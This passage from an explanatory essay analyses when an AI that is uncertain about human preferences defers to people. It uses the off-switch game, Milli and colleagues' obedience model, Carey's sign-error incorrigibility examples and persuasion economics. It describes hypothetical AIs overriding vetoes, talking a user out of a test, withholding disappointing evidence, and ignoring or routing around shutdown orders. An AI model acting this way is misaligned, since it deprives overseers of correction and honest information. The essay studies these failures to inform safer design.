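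Neth's error rate also covers more than Alice's bad judgment. Alice might lie about what she wants or deceive herself about it, or Rob might mishear her "yes" as a "no" over a noisy line. Mishearing isn't Alice's fault, but it affects Rob's calculation in the same way. An AI that doubts its own ability to understand people therefore has less reason to defer to them, even though some would expect such modesty to make it more deferential.

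One could try to prevent this by building Rob to assume that Alice's answers are never misleading. Neth objects that such an AI would be much worse at tasks that require an accurate understanding of human psychology, such as playing Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and bluff. A low error rate doesn't guarantee that Rob will defer either, because at any rate above zero, Rob stops deferring if it is confident enough.

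Neth's Rob would be happy to hear Alice's answer but not to be bound by it. If her answers mislead Rob 2% of the time and she says no, Rob should then think it 84% likely that she would dislike the hotel. Deferring would require Rob to cancel, but it would still want to book, because it expects her to lose only 5 if she dislikes the hotel and to gain 45 if she likes it. Booking is therefore worth 2.8 on average even after she refuses.

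If Rob's overconfidence is below the tolerance, a "no" from Alice would convince Rob that the booking was a bad idea, so Rob loses nothing by being bound to her answer. Above the tolerance, her "no" wouldn't convince Rob, and Rob would be better off ignoring her. An AI in this game therefore defers only if it expects to agree with a veto after hearing it.

If the person can say more than yes or no, an AI may prefer to keep the final decision even when it trusts her more than itself. *local trust* gives the example of a forecaster who is better than you at predicting rain but slightly overconfident. When she says 75%, you should believe 70%. You would rather let her place your bets than rely on your own prior guess, but you would do even better to hear her forecast and then bet for yourself. You could then turn down a bet that she would accept but that is worth taking only if rain is at least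 72% likely. This advantage comes from correcting her overconfidence, so an AI that wrongly thought it could do this would wrongly expect to gain by keeping the final decision.

The point of making an AI uncertain about human preferences was that nobody knows how to write those preferences down correctly. Neth concludes from the hotel example that if answers can mislead, whether Rob defers depends on its prior, the beliefs about Alice's preferences that it starts with. The correct prior is presumably just as hard to write down. Rob may be right to overrule Alice if its prior is reasonable, but with a strange prior it would overrule her for reasons that seem equally good to it.

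### When deferring is the mistake

This does not make confidence harmful in itself. The overprecise Rob with the range from −5 to 25 would still ask Alice if it believed she erred 3% of the time.

An AI can also defer too much. Suppose Rob is underconfident and believes the booking's value to Alice lies between −90 and 110, when the true range is −40 to 60. Rob will then defer to Alice as long as she errs less than 40% of the time. If she errs 35% of the time, Rob asks her and expects to gain 2.6, but asking actually loses 1.1. Alice would be better off with an AI that booked without asking her if she errs more than 30.8% of the time.

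In Russell's version of the hotel, too much deference is the smaller mistake. Asking an Alice who is no better than a coin loses 5 in expected value compared with booking, while bypassing an Alice who never errs loses 8. But if the range from −10 to 90 is accurate, asking the first Alice loses 20 and bypassing the second loses only 0.5. Making an AI less sure of itself as a precaution therefore risks a small loss on doubtful decisions but a large one on decisions that are nearly always right.

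The Rob that believed Alice errs 35% of the time would have been correct to bypass her if she really did. It would have made the same calculation and the same choice whether or not its belief was true, so one would need a record of how often Alice is right to tell whether it was overplacing itself.

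## Why would an overconfident AI try to change a person's mind?

The AI in the off-switch game can bypass a person's veto, but it can't affect how she uses the veto. A real assistant often can, because it chooses what to tell her. If it thinks she is about to make a mistake, it can leave the decision with her and try to change what she believes. Showing her good evidence usually improves her decision. But overconfidence can lead even an AI with the same goals as hers to talk her out of looking for evidence instead, which can make her decision worse.

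### Running the test or skipping it

Suppose the shop owner is deciding whether to open a second stall. Approving a good plan or rejecting a bad one is worth 1 to her, and a wrong decision is worth 0. The assistant cares only that she decides correctly. She gives the plan a 40% chance of being good, so without more evidence she would reject it. She could also run a trial weekend, which gives the right verdict 80% of the time whether the plan is good or bad.

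She would follow the trial's result, because a favourable one would raise her estimate from 40% to 73% and an unfavourable one would lower it to 14%. She would then decide correctly 80% of the time. The assistant also values the trial at 0.8, whatever it thinks of the plan, because the trial is equally accurate for good and bad plans.

But the assistant may be able to win her approval without a trial, for example by praising the plan so confidently that she agrees on the spot. Her decision would then be right only if the plan is good, so the assistant values this option at the probability it assigns to the plan being good.

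| Assistant's confidence in the plan | She decides with no trial or persuasion | She follows the trial | She approves without a trial | Assistant prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Trial |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Approval without a trial |

If 60% is the right figure, approval without a trial is worth 0.6. The assistant that is 90% sure expects to gain her 0.1 by skipping the trial, but she loses 0.2 instead.

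The assistant switches from testing to bypassing the test once its confidence exceeds the trial's 80% accuracy. Above that same threshold, an unfavourable result would no longer change its mind. At 60% confidence, such a result would lower its estimate to 27%, and it would agree that she should reject the plan. At 90%, its estimate would fall only to 69%, so it would think the trial had led her to reject a good plan. Similarly, Rob's willingness to be bound by Alice's veto depended on whether a "no" would convince him.

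If the assistant can't win approval without a trial, overconfidence makes it more eager to run one. It expects the trial to improve the owner's decision by 0.7 if it is 90% sure of the plan and by 0.4 if it is 60% sure. The owner, who expects to be right 60% of the time without a trial, expects an improvement of only 0.2. So overconfidence can lead an AI either to inform a person or to keep her uninformed, depending on what it can do.

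### Disagreement as a reason to look for evidence

*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) studies an adviser and a decision-maker who want the same decision in every situation but start with different beliefs. The adviser can work to find a piece of evidence. He can withhold what he finds but can't falsify it, and the decision-maker knows that they disagree. Both lose the square of the distance between her decision and the right one.

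In the shop, suppose the owner's best guess is that she should order 40 crates of oranges, while the assistant's is 60. Each guess has a standard deviation of 20. A sales trial would be as informative as what they already believe, so each would move halfway towards its result, and the gap between them would shrink from 20 crates to 10. More generally, a gap of μ shrinks to (1 − ρ)μ, where ρ is the weight that both put on the evidence. If both will see the result, the value of the evidence to the assistant is

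$$\rho\sigma_0^2+\bigl[\mu^2-(1-\rho)^2\mu^2\bigr]$$

where σ₀ is the standard deviation of each guess. The first term, 200 in this example, is the benefit of knowing more about demand. The second, 300, is what the assistant expects to gain by moving the owner's order closer to its own estimate. An assistant that agreed with her from the start would have only the first term, so disagreement makes the evidence two and a half times as valuable to it.

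The owner expects the trial to bring the assistant round to her view. *Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) proves more generally that, under certain conditions on the beliefs and the evidence, a person expects more informative evidence to move someone else's average estimate towards her own. In the stall example, the assistant is 90% sure and expects the trial to raise the owner's estimate from 40% to about 58% on average, while the owner expects her own estimate to stay at 40% on average.

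This motive arises only from disagreement about facts. An assistant that agreed with the owner about demand but liked large orders would have no reason to expect the evidence to favour its preference. Che and Kartik find that such a bias gives an adviser no extra reason to look for evidence if both parties will see the result.

Disagreeing with the owner also gives the assistant a reason to hide what it finds. If only the assistant sees the sales figures, it will withhold moderately disappointing ones, because the owner would cut her order more than the assistant thinks she should. It will still reveal very bad figures, because without them she would order too much, even by the assistant's own estimate.

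A sensible owner will therefore be suspicious when the assistant reports nothing. Suppose she leans towards the stall, at 55%, and thinks there is an even chance that the assistant has run a trial and would hide a bad result. If it stays silent, her estimate falls to 45% and she rejects the plan. Che and Kartik call this effect prejudice, although it is a rational response. The effect gives the adviser a second reason to look for evidence, because silence lowers her estimate even if the adviser has found nothing.

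"Opinions as Incentives" concludes that a decision-maker should choose an adviser who disagrees with her slightly over one who fully agrees, because the slight disagreement leads the adviser to put worthwhile extra effort into gathering evidence while hiding almost none of it. If the amount of evidence is fixed, however, the adviser who agrees with her is best. An AI that will run whatever tests its user asks for seems closer to that second case, so the argument is a weak reason to welcome overconfidence in an AI.

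### Choosing which evidence exists

Che and Kartik's adviser controls how hard he looks for evidence, but not what kind he might find. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, Alonso and Câmara (2016) let a "sender" design any experiment, whose result a "receiver" will see. The sender has no private information and can't lie about the result. The receiver knows how the experiment works, knows that the sender disagrees with him, and updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule.

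In their main example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to put as much effort as possible into a new project. The project's benefit to the bureaucrat's agency is 1, 1.5 or 2, and his effort equals the benefit he expects.

| Benefit to the agency | Politician's probability | Bureaucrat's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 5% | 50% |

The bureaucrat starts out more optimistic than the politician and puts in an effort of 1.7. If a pilot study revealed the exact benefit, the politician would expect his effort to fall to 1.1 on average. She does better with a study that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. His effort falls to 1.5 if it is, and rises to 1.83 if it isn't, because he then rules out the middle value. The politician thinks there is a 90% chance that the benefit isn't 1.5, so she expects an average effort of 1.8. The bureaucrat puts that chance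 at 60% and expects his effort to average 1.7, the same as before.

If the politician and the bureaucrat had shared the same beliefs, no study could have raised the average effort that the politician expected. They agree on how the study works and on how each result would affect the bureaucrat's effort. They disagree only about which result is likely, and the politician designs the study to exploit that disagreement.

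Alonso and Câmara prove that a sender can gain from some experiment for almost every pair of differing beliefs. Their main condition is that the receiver's action depends on his beliefs only through the expected value of some quantity, such as the project's benefit. There must also be at least three possible states of the world, and the sender's payoff must vary smoothly with the action and respond to small changes in it. Neither party may rule out a state that the other considers possible. The theorem doesn't cover the stall example, which has only two states. Alonso and Câmara also describe a two-state case with extreme conflict in which the sender never gains, whatever the sender and receiver believe.

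The politician wants effort even if the project is poor, which makes her unlike an AI that shares a person's goals. The theorem applies to shared goals too, but the gain there may come simply from informing the receiver, which is harmless. A different result in the paper says more about overconfidence. Write p_S and p_R for the probabilities that the sender and the receiver give to each state. For any experiment that both understand,

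$$\mathbb{E}_S[u_S]=\mathbb{E}_R\!\left[\frac{p_S}{p_R}\,u_S\right]$$

A sender with different beliefs chooses the same experiments as one who shares the receiver's beliefs but weights the outcomes in each state differently. In the stall example, the weights are the assistant's probabilities divided by the owner's: 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 if the plan is good and 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.17 if it is bad. The overconfident assistant acts as if it agreed with the owner's 40% but thought that approving a good plan mattered 13.5 times as much as rejecting a bad one.

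The owner couldn't tell from the AI's choice of tests whether it was too sure of the plan or had different priorities. She would need other evidence, such as its record of forecasts on questions whose answers she later learned.

### Evidence that settles the question

If the trial were perfectly accurate and cost nothing, the assistant and the owner would both want to run it, because her decision would then be certain to be right, an outcome both value at 1. The assistant values approval without the trial only at its own confidence, so even an assistant that was 99% sure would prefer the trial. In Che and Kartik's model, the remaining gap of (1 − ρ)μ also falls to zero as the evidence becomes perfect. Overconfidence would still make the assistant wrong about what the trial will find, but it would give the assistant no reason to avoid the trial.

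This depends on shared goals. The politician would rather not run a study that revealed everything, because she wants effort whatever the truth is. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) model an AI that knows the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions and wants the person to answer "yes" as often as possible. They prove that when the AI chooses the signals that suit it best, the person can expect at most 1.5 times as many correct answers as she would get from her prior beliefs alone.

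Gathering evidence must also use few resources. If a perfect trial used resources worth 0.15, the assistant that was 90% sure would skip it, since 0.9 is more than 0.85, while the one that was 60% sure would still run it. Many plans can't be fully tested in advance, whatever resources are available. For example, people can learn little from a trial weekend about how a stall will do in its third winter.

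The two must also agree on how good the evidence is. Suppose the assistant has the right confidence in the plan, 60%, but wrongly thinks the trial is right only 55% of the time. It will then prefer approval without a trial, which again leaves the owner 0.2 worse off. An AI can therefore bypass either a person or evidence because it underrates them.

*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) suggests that when an algorithm and a person hold different beliefs, letting the algorithm choose which facts to show but not manipulate them may still lead to reasonable decisions. It leaves that case to future work, however, and Alonso and Câmara's politician gets her way without manipulating any facts.

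### Authority for the confident

An owner tired of being persuaded could let the assistant decide. Che and Kartik find that this gives an adviser less reason to look for evidence. Once the assistant can order 60 crates itself, it no longer needs evidence to move the owner from 40, so the sales trial is worth only 200 to it, down from 500. When both sides can look for evidence and both see whatever either finds, the decision-maker always does better by keeping her authority, however much they disagree.

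In *Experimentation and Persuasion in Political Organizations*, Hirsch (2016) models people who share goals but disagree about policy, and finds instead that the person in charge often defers to the agent to motivate him, and learns more from the results. This argument matters for an AI only if the AI works less hard on plans it doesn't believe in.

In Espitia's model, a firm can gain from an overprecise employee. The firm's loss from delegating has three sources: uncertainty that nobody can remove, the employee's average bias, and differences between how the employee responds to news and how the firm would. The employee's confidence affects only the third.

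One of Espitia's numerical examples can be applied to the shop. The right order is either 0 or 10 crates, with equal probability, and a buyer has a report that is right 80% of the time. The loss is the squared distance from the right order. Given the report, the firm would order 2 or 8 crates. A reluctant buyer dislikes extremes and would want 3 crates when the firm wants none, and 6.3 when it wants 10. If he is calibrated, he orders 3.7 or 5.7. If he treats the report as certain, he orders 3 or 6.3, which is closer to the firm's 2 or 8.

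| Who decides | Firm's average loss with a reluctant buyer | Firm's average loss with a buyer who shares its goals |
|---|---|---|
| The firm, without the report | 25 | 25 |
| A calibrated buyer | 20.1 | 16 |
| A buyer who treats the report as certain | 17.9 | 20 |

(Espitia gives the figures of 25 and 17.9 for the reluctant buyer, and the rest follow from the same set-up.) Overconfidence helps with the reluctant buyer because it partly offsets his reluctance. A calibrated buyer who shares the firm's goals has no reluctance to offset and already responds to the report as the firm would. If he becomes overconfident, he orders 0 or 10 instead of 2 or 8, and the firm's loss rises from 16 to 20.

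Overconfidence doesn't help with a constant conflict of interest either. A firm whose buyer always wants two crates too many should still want him to be calibrated, because overconfidence wouldn't reduce the excess.

The last column also shows that an overconfident buyer who shares the firm's goals can still be better than no buyer. The firm loses 20 when he decides, compared with 25 when it decides without the report. An owner might therefore be right to give authority to an overconfident AI if she can't use its information any other way. She would do better still to get the report and decide for herself.

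In Espitia's model, a firm can sensibly delegate to an employee who treats his information as certain, but it never delegates to one who ignores his information unless he is unbiased on average. For example, a buyer who barely uses his report brings the firm his bias but little information, so the firm would rather decide alone. An AI could therefore gain authority by being confident, even if it wasn't seeking authority. The model assumes that the firm knows the employee's goals and confidence. An owner who mistook an aligned assistant for a reluctant one would make it too confident.

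### Sounding surer than one is

Advisers can also overstate their confidence because it helps them win influence. Hertz, Palminteri and colleagues (2017), in *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving*, had people compete with a rival adviser for a client looking for a coin in a black or a white urn. In each round, the client first chose whose advice to follow. The advisers then saw a grid of black and white squares for half a second. The share of black squares was the probability that the coin was in the black urn. The advisers gave their advice on a ten-level scale from certainty about one urn to certainty about the other.

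The participants gave advice with more confidence than the grid justified, and they were more overconfident when the client was ignoring them. They were most overconfident when they had recently done better than their rival but the client had still chosen the rival. The client and the rival were computer programs, but the pattern also appeared when people played all three roles.

This fits a theory by the statisticians Bayarri and DeGroot, in which an ignored adviser should exaggerate and a trusted one should hedge to protect his position. About a third of the participants did the opposite, becoming more confident when the client chose them. The overall overconfidence might also be partly sincere, since half a second is little time to judge a grid. The difference in advisers' confidence between being ignored and being chosen is better evidence of strategy, because an adviser learns nothing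 new about the urns from being ignored.

People will also pay for influence. In *Self-competence increases the willingness to pay for social influence* (Hertz, Tyropoulou and colleagues, 2020), advisers in a similar game could give up some of their earnings to make the client more likely to choose them. In each of the first two experiments, more than three-quarters of the 49 participants paid at least once. They were especially likely to pay after the client ignored them and their advice turned out to be right. These advisers wanted more influence when they had just shown that they deserved it, which doesn't require overconfidence.

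Strategic exaggeration can also turn into real belief. *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019) reports an experiment with 688 people, half of whom learned after a difficult task that they could earn money by convincing others they had done well. This group became more overconfident in private. Participants bet on their own performance, so they had a financial incentive to report what they really believed, as van der Weele and Schwardmann explain in *Show me someone without an ego, and I’ll show you a loser*. The researchers also raised or lowered people's confidence with noisy feedback, and higher confidence made people more persuasive.

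Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found that people overestimated their performance more when they expected to have to persuade others. When they could gather feedback on how they had done, they did so in ways that made it more flattering.

In these experiments, people first wanted to persuade others and then became overconfident. An AI rewarded in training for convincing people might become overconfident in the same way, although experiments on humans can't establish this. Its overconfidence would then be partly an effect of influence-seeking, and a calibration test might not detect it if the AI had nobody to convince during the test.

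## What if the AI's model of human preferences is wrong?

Rob, the hotel-booking assistant, was overprecise because we assumed a range that was too narrow. An AI that learns from evidence works out its own range instead. More evidence can correct its mistakes only if the truth is among the possibilities it considers. Otherwise, its model is misspecified, and more evidence can make it more confident without making it more accurate.

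### How evidence can produce false confidence

Suppose the shop assistant considers only two possibilities, that 20% of customers want oranges or that 80% do, and initially thinks them equally likely. In fact, 50% want oranges. The assistant asks 100 customers, and 55 say yes. Each yes multiplies the odds in favor of 80% by four and each no divides them by four, so ten more yeses than noes bring the odds to 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. If 5,050 out of 10,000 customers had said yes, the odds would be about 10⁶⁰ to one.

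*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) uses a similar case to explain how a Bayesian can become strongly convinced of one of two equally bad models. Bayes' rule only compares the possibilities with each other, so the assistant never notices that 55 yeses would be extremely unlikely if 80% of customers wanted oranges. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) therefore recommends checking a model with non-Bayesian methods.

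This is a general problem with models that leave out the truth. Jewson (2026) explains in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that a Bayesian's beliefs then normally settle on whichever possibility in the model is closest to the truth, and the width of the resulting range no longer reliably indicates how far off the estimate may be. More data reduces the effect of poor starting beliefs, but generally not the effect of a misspecified model.

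An AI's own behaviour can also keep it from discovering that its model is wrong. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI with a misspecified model can settle into actions that produce only evidence that supports those actions. For example, an AI that can't distinguish users' approval from correctness may learn from approval to agree with users.

### An AI that learns from orders

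Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study an AI that learns what a person wants from the orders she gives. They call their model a supervision POMDP, short for "partially observable Markov decision process". At each step, the person orders an action, and the AI then decides which action to take. The value of an action a is a weighted sum of its features:

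$$R(a)=\theta_1\phi_1(a)+\dots+\theta_d\phi_d(a)$$

For an order of oranges, the features φ might be price, ripeness and shelf life, and the weights θ are how much the owner cares about each. She knows the weights, while the AI has to infer them. Milli and colleagues mostly study a version in which an action at one step doesn't affect the options at later steps.

The person sometimes errs. The chance that she orders action a is proportional to

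$$e^{R(a)/\beta}$$

When she has only two options, this is the curve Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used in the off-switch game, and a higher β again means she errs more often.

Milli and colleagues define two measures. Obedience is the probability that the AI's action aₙ at step n matches the order oₙ. The autonomy advantage is the average extra value of the AI's action over the action she ordered:

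$$\mathcal{O}_n=P(a_n=o_n),\qquad A_n=\mathbb{E}[R(a_n)-R(o_n)]$$

A blindly obedient AI has an obedience of 1 and an advantage of zero, so an AI can have a positive advantage only if it sometimes disobeys.

Milli and colleagues then prove that an AI with a correct model never has a negative advantage. Because R is a weighted sum, an action's expected value is its value under the AI's average estimate of the weights, given all the orders so far. The best AI takes the action with the highest expected value. The person's order is always one of its options, so it disobeys only when it expects to do better, and with a correct model its expectations are right on average. They also prove that this AI obeys every order only if the person never errs.

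An AI can improve on the orders of someone who knows her own preferences, because random mistakes cancel out over many orders. Suppose the owner buys oranges from one of two suppliers each morning, the cheaper one is always better, and she picks it 90% of the time. An assistant that has watched her for a few months will know that she wants the cheaper oranges. When she orders the more expensive ones, it can tell that she has made a mistake.

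Milli and colleagues ran simulations with 10 actions and 10 features, drawing the weights and features at random from normal distributions. They set β to 2, so the person was about 2.7 times as likely to order one action as another worth 2 less. The AI did better than a blindly obedient one. Over time, its advantage rose towards the maximum possible, and its obedience fell until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. With a more error-prone person, the advantage was eventually larger but took longer to appear, because her orders revealed less about what she wanted.

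### Missing and superfluous features

Now suppose that the cheaper oranges are unripe on 30% of mornings, making the more expensive ones the better choice on those days. The owner still picks the better supplier 90% of the time, but the assistant has no information about ripeness. It sees her order the cheaper oranges on 66% of mornings (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). It concludes that she wants the cheaper oranges and mistakenly orders the more expensive ones 34% of the time.

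| | Cheaper oranges always better | Cheaper oranges better on 70% of mornings |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's estimate of its own accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Assistant's true accuracy | 100% | 70% |
| Assistant's estimate of the owner's accuracy | 90% | 66% |
| Owner's true accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| How often the assistant follows her order | 90% | 66% |
| Effect of its disobedience on accuracy | +10 points | −20 points |

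One missing feature makes the assistant both overestimate itself and underestimate the owner. It believes it is 34 points better than she is, when it is 20 points worse. More mornings of data won't help, since she will keep ordering the more expensive oranges about a third of the time. Testing its forecasts wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the assistant correctly predicts that she will order the cheaper oranges on 66% of mornings.

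The simulations by Milli and colleagues show the same pattern. An AI that lacked some of the features obeyed less than it would have with the correct model, and its advantage could be negative, meaning blind obedience would have served the person better. An AI with extra features obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, but its advantage was still positive and rose to the maximum.

This is probably because extra features give the AI more ways to make sense of an order. If the assistant also tracks the colour of the crates, it may at first interpret a mistaken order as a sign that the owner prefers blue crates, and follow it. After enough orders, it will learn that she doesn't care about colour. But an assistant that doesn't track ripeness can never learn that she cares about it.

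Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features. This is good advice for a model like theirs, which just adds features together, but a complete list of features would not be enough if the AI combined them wrongly. Suppose an AI that orders oranges assumes each crate adds the same value for the owner. It will think a large order is best if she likes having more oranges and a small one is best if she doesn't. No weight on the number of crates makes a medium order best, so if she asks for one because her storeroom is small, the AI will never follow her instruction.

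### A wrong estimate of how often she errs

The best AI in Milli and colleagues' proof is Bayesian. It starts with beliefs about the weights, updates them after each order and acts on the average weights under those beliefs. Milli and colleagues compare it with a simpler AI that uses maximum likelihood. The simpler AI ignores prior beliefs and picks the weights that make her orders so far most probable.

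The simpler AI is robust to a wrong estimate of β. The human's orders depend only on the ratio θ/β, so if the AI's estimate of β is twice the true value, its estimates of all the weights double too. It treats her as twice as careless but also as caring twice as much about everything. Doubling every weight leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged, so the AI acts as it would have with the correct β.

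The Bayesian AI can't adjust so freely, because its prior beliefs limit how large the weights are likely to be. If it overestimates how careless a person is, it treats her orders as weak evidence, stays too close to its prior beliefs, and listens to her too little. The same mistake doesn't affect the maximum-likelihood AI. But when the Bayesian AI's beliefs are correct, the maximum-likelihood AI does no better, and often does worse.

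Milli and colleagues prove that the maximum-likelihood AI also follows the person's first order, as long as some set of weights would make that order the best and the AI limits the weights to some very large maximum size. A Bayesian AI with strong prior beliefs may refuse even that order. The maximum-likelihood result doesn't contradict the simulations by Benavoli and colleagues, in which an AI with a single best estimate never deferred. That AI had to decide whether to ask, whereas the maximum-likelihood AI hears the order before it acts and includes it in its estimate.

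Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an AI that assumes this kind of noisy choice can still learn to rank courses of action as the person does if it is wrong about β, but not if it is wrong about anything else in how she chooses. Even a mild error about how much she discounts the future, or about what her actions lead to, can produce a very large error in the preferences the AI infers.

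Short-sightedness is one example. In *Human irrationality* (2021), a simulated person looks only a few steps ahead and heads for a nearby reward because she hasn't seen a better one further away. An AI that assumes she errs only at random infers that she prefers the nearby reward. In these experiments, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did far more harm than the irrationality itself. Similarly, a commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a forum post about AIs that learn a person's preferences while assisting her, writes that an irrational person causes few problems as long as the AI knows exactly how she is irrational.

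Nobody knows exactly how people's preferences produce their behaviour, so it matters whether an AI can infer preferences accurately from an almost correct model of that relationship. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) show that small biases in behaviour can lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred preferences. They also show that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred preferences grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Skalse and Abate dispute that these assumptions are reasonable, objecting that Hong and Bhatia assume a single set of preferences fits the person's behaviour best, when in most real cases several fit equally well.

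### Testing for missing features

The maximum-likelihood AI should follow nearly every first order, so Milli and colleagues treat failure to do so as a warning sign. At first, the AI obeys every order. For each order in this period, it also estimates the weights from that order alone and checks whether it would have followed the order based on that estimate. If it would have refused more than a small share of the orders, it concludes that its model is wrong and keeps obeying. Otherwise, it starts to act on its own estimates.

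In simulations with an initial period of ten orders, this AI did better than the plain maximum-likelihood AI when features were missing, and just as well when none were. This is a good result for such a simple test, especially as nobody has to know which features are missing to use it.

The test can detect only orders that the AI can't explain at all. If there are ten options and the AI's model includes only one feature, only the options that score highest and lowest on that feature can be best, so the AI will fail to explain many of the person's orders. If the model includes nine of the ten features, the AI can virtually always find weights that make any one order the best, and it will pass. The assistant that doesn't know about ripeness also passes, because each order taken alone fits an owner who likes either cheap oranges or expensive ones. It then starts to overrule her and is right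 70% of the time instead of 90%.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a way for a robot to look for the same problem, by estimating how well any of its hypotheses explains what a person does. In one scenario, a person pushes a robot's arm down to make it carry a cup closer to the table, but the robot has no feature for distance from the table. Her push looks unlikely under every hypothesis, so the robot's confidence in its interpretation drops. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can still mistake a missing feature for slight noise in what the person does, especially if it has many hypotheses to choose from. The assistant makes the same mistake when it treats the 34% of orders it can't explain as the owner's errors. If it treated them as evidence that its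 own model was wrong, it would have a reason to defer to her.

### A sign error that no order can correct

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) objects that Milli and colleagues' proof relies on the AI having correct beliefs about the person's preferences. Carey changes their model so that the AI may contain a programming error. The AI chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The person knows whether the risky action is good or bad in this case, and the AI thinks each is equally likely.

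| | Good case | Bad case |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, value according to a faulty AI | 2 | 54 |

The AI has a 10% chance of being faulty, with a plus sign where there should be a minus sign. A faulty AI takes the risky action whatever the person orders, since both 2 and 54 are more than 1. The AI is faulty in a bad case 5% of the time, and each such case loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No instruction can prevent this loss, and the other 95% of cases are worth at most 2 each, so they add at most 1.9 to the average. Even if the person always orders the better action, she loses 1.05 on average.

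Like the Rob who believed in a range from 5 to 15, the faulty AI is sure the risky action is good and uncertain only about how good, so it has nothing to gain from the human's advice. The discussion of *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* includes a similar example, in which an AI is convinced you love vanilla ice cream. If you ask it for chocolate, it may decide that you are biased against admitting your plain tastes.

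Carey then lets the person order a shutdown, worth zero, after the AI starts down the risky path but before it does any harm. A faulty AI that is free to ignore the order will do so, because it expects 2 or 54 from continuing. If the programmers hard-code the AI to shut down when told, the person can order the safe action and then order a shutdown if the AI takes the risky path anyway. A working AI takes the safe action and earns 1, and a faulty one shuts down and earns zero, so the game is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

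This works only if the AI can't avoid the point where the person can order a shutdown. If there is another route to the risky action, a faulty AI will take it. Carey considers rewarding the AI for accepting shutdown, but finds that this works only in special circumstances.

| Version of the game | What a faulty AI does in a bad case | Person's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown order that the AI may ignore | Ignores it | Negative |
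| Hard-coded shutdown | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Hard-coded shutdown that the AI can avoid | Avoids it | Negative |
| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as a working AI also does | 0 |
| The same, with compensation for shutting down, where avoiding it costs a little | Shuts down | Positive |
| The same, with compensation for shutting down, where avoiding it pays a little | Avoids it | Negative |

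In the last two rows, the compensation equals what the AI, at the point of shutdown, would expect to earn by continuing. This makes the AI indifferent between shutting down and continuing, so even a tiny benefit, such as being able to reuse the button's hardware, would be enough to make it avoid shutdown.

### A better model or a separate override

Using a richer model, as Milli and colleagues advise, would solve this particular problem. In their model, a weight can be positive or negative, so an AI that started with the wrong sign could learn the right one from the human's orders. Carey's faulty AI considers only two possibilities, and the risky action looks good under both.

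Carey also describes an AI that can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. During the initial period of obedience, the AI sees the person choose this "action" every time, so it predicts her perfectly and passes the test. After that, it always performs the bad version. If the good action was shutting down, the AI will permanently ignore her shutdown orders. More features wouldn't help, because the AI's record of her orders is wrong.

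Richer models also have difficulties. Carey points out that no real system could reason about every possible world and set of values, so programmers will rely on approximations, which may contain errors. An AI that must learn both a person's preferences and her failings from the same behaviour also faces ambiguity. The assistant could attribute her orders for more expensive oranges to carelessness or to something she knows about the fruit, and the simpler explanation isn't always right.

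A contributor to *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* replies to Carey that every method, including an override, can fail if programmers implement it wrongly. Carey answers that programmers could rigorously check a small shutdown module, whereas the guarantee from uncertainty requires them to get the AI's starting beliefs, reward function and categories of action right.

An override is still useful when the person makes mistakes. Suppose the AI can't avoid the shutdown point, and the person always orders the better action first but gives the wrong answer at the shutdown point 10% of the time. Her average result is 1.1, compared with −1.05 without the override. If the AI were certain to be working properly, the override would lower her average from 1.5 to 1.4, because she would sometimes stop a good action. With these payoffs, the override is worth having once the chance of a sign error exceeds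 about 0.4%, so designers would need to be very sure of their model to leave it out.

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) later define obedience as shutting down whenever the person asks, regardless of what the AI believes. Obedience alone doesn't guarantee a good outcome, so they add that the AI must ensure she asks whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and that shutting down must not itself leave her worse off. They prove that an AI that meets all three conditions does no harm on average.

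Keeping the AI from working around the override is harder. The more a faulty AI in Carey's game overrates its plan, the more it expects to gain by avoiding shutdown, up to 54. Carey therefore wants an AI that has no incentive to remove or ignore its shutdown module and a small incentive to keep it, even when other parts of the system are wrong. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't provide a design.

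## Would a well-calibrated AI always defer?

In most of the examples so far, an AI bypassed people because it was wrong about itself, about them or about what they wanted. A well-calibrated AI makes fewer of these mistakes. But it may also correctly conclude that it can do better without people, so accurate beliefs alone may not keep it under human control.

### An AI that has finished learning

In the off-switch game, the AI lets the person decide because her decision gives it information it lacks. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that this reason is temporary. In what they call the "problem of fully updated deference," an AI that is unsure what people want may do best by learning all it can from them and then acting without them.

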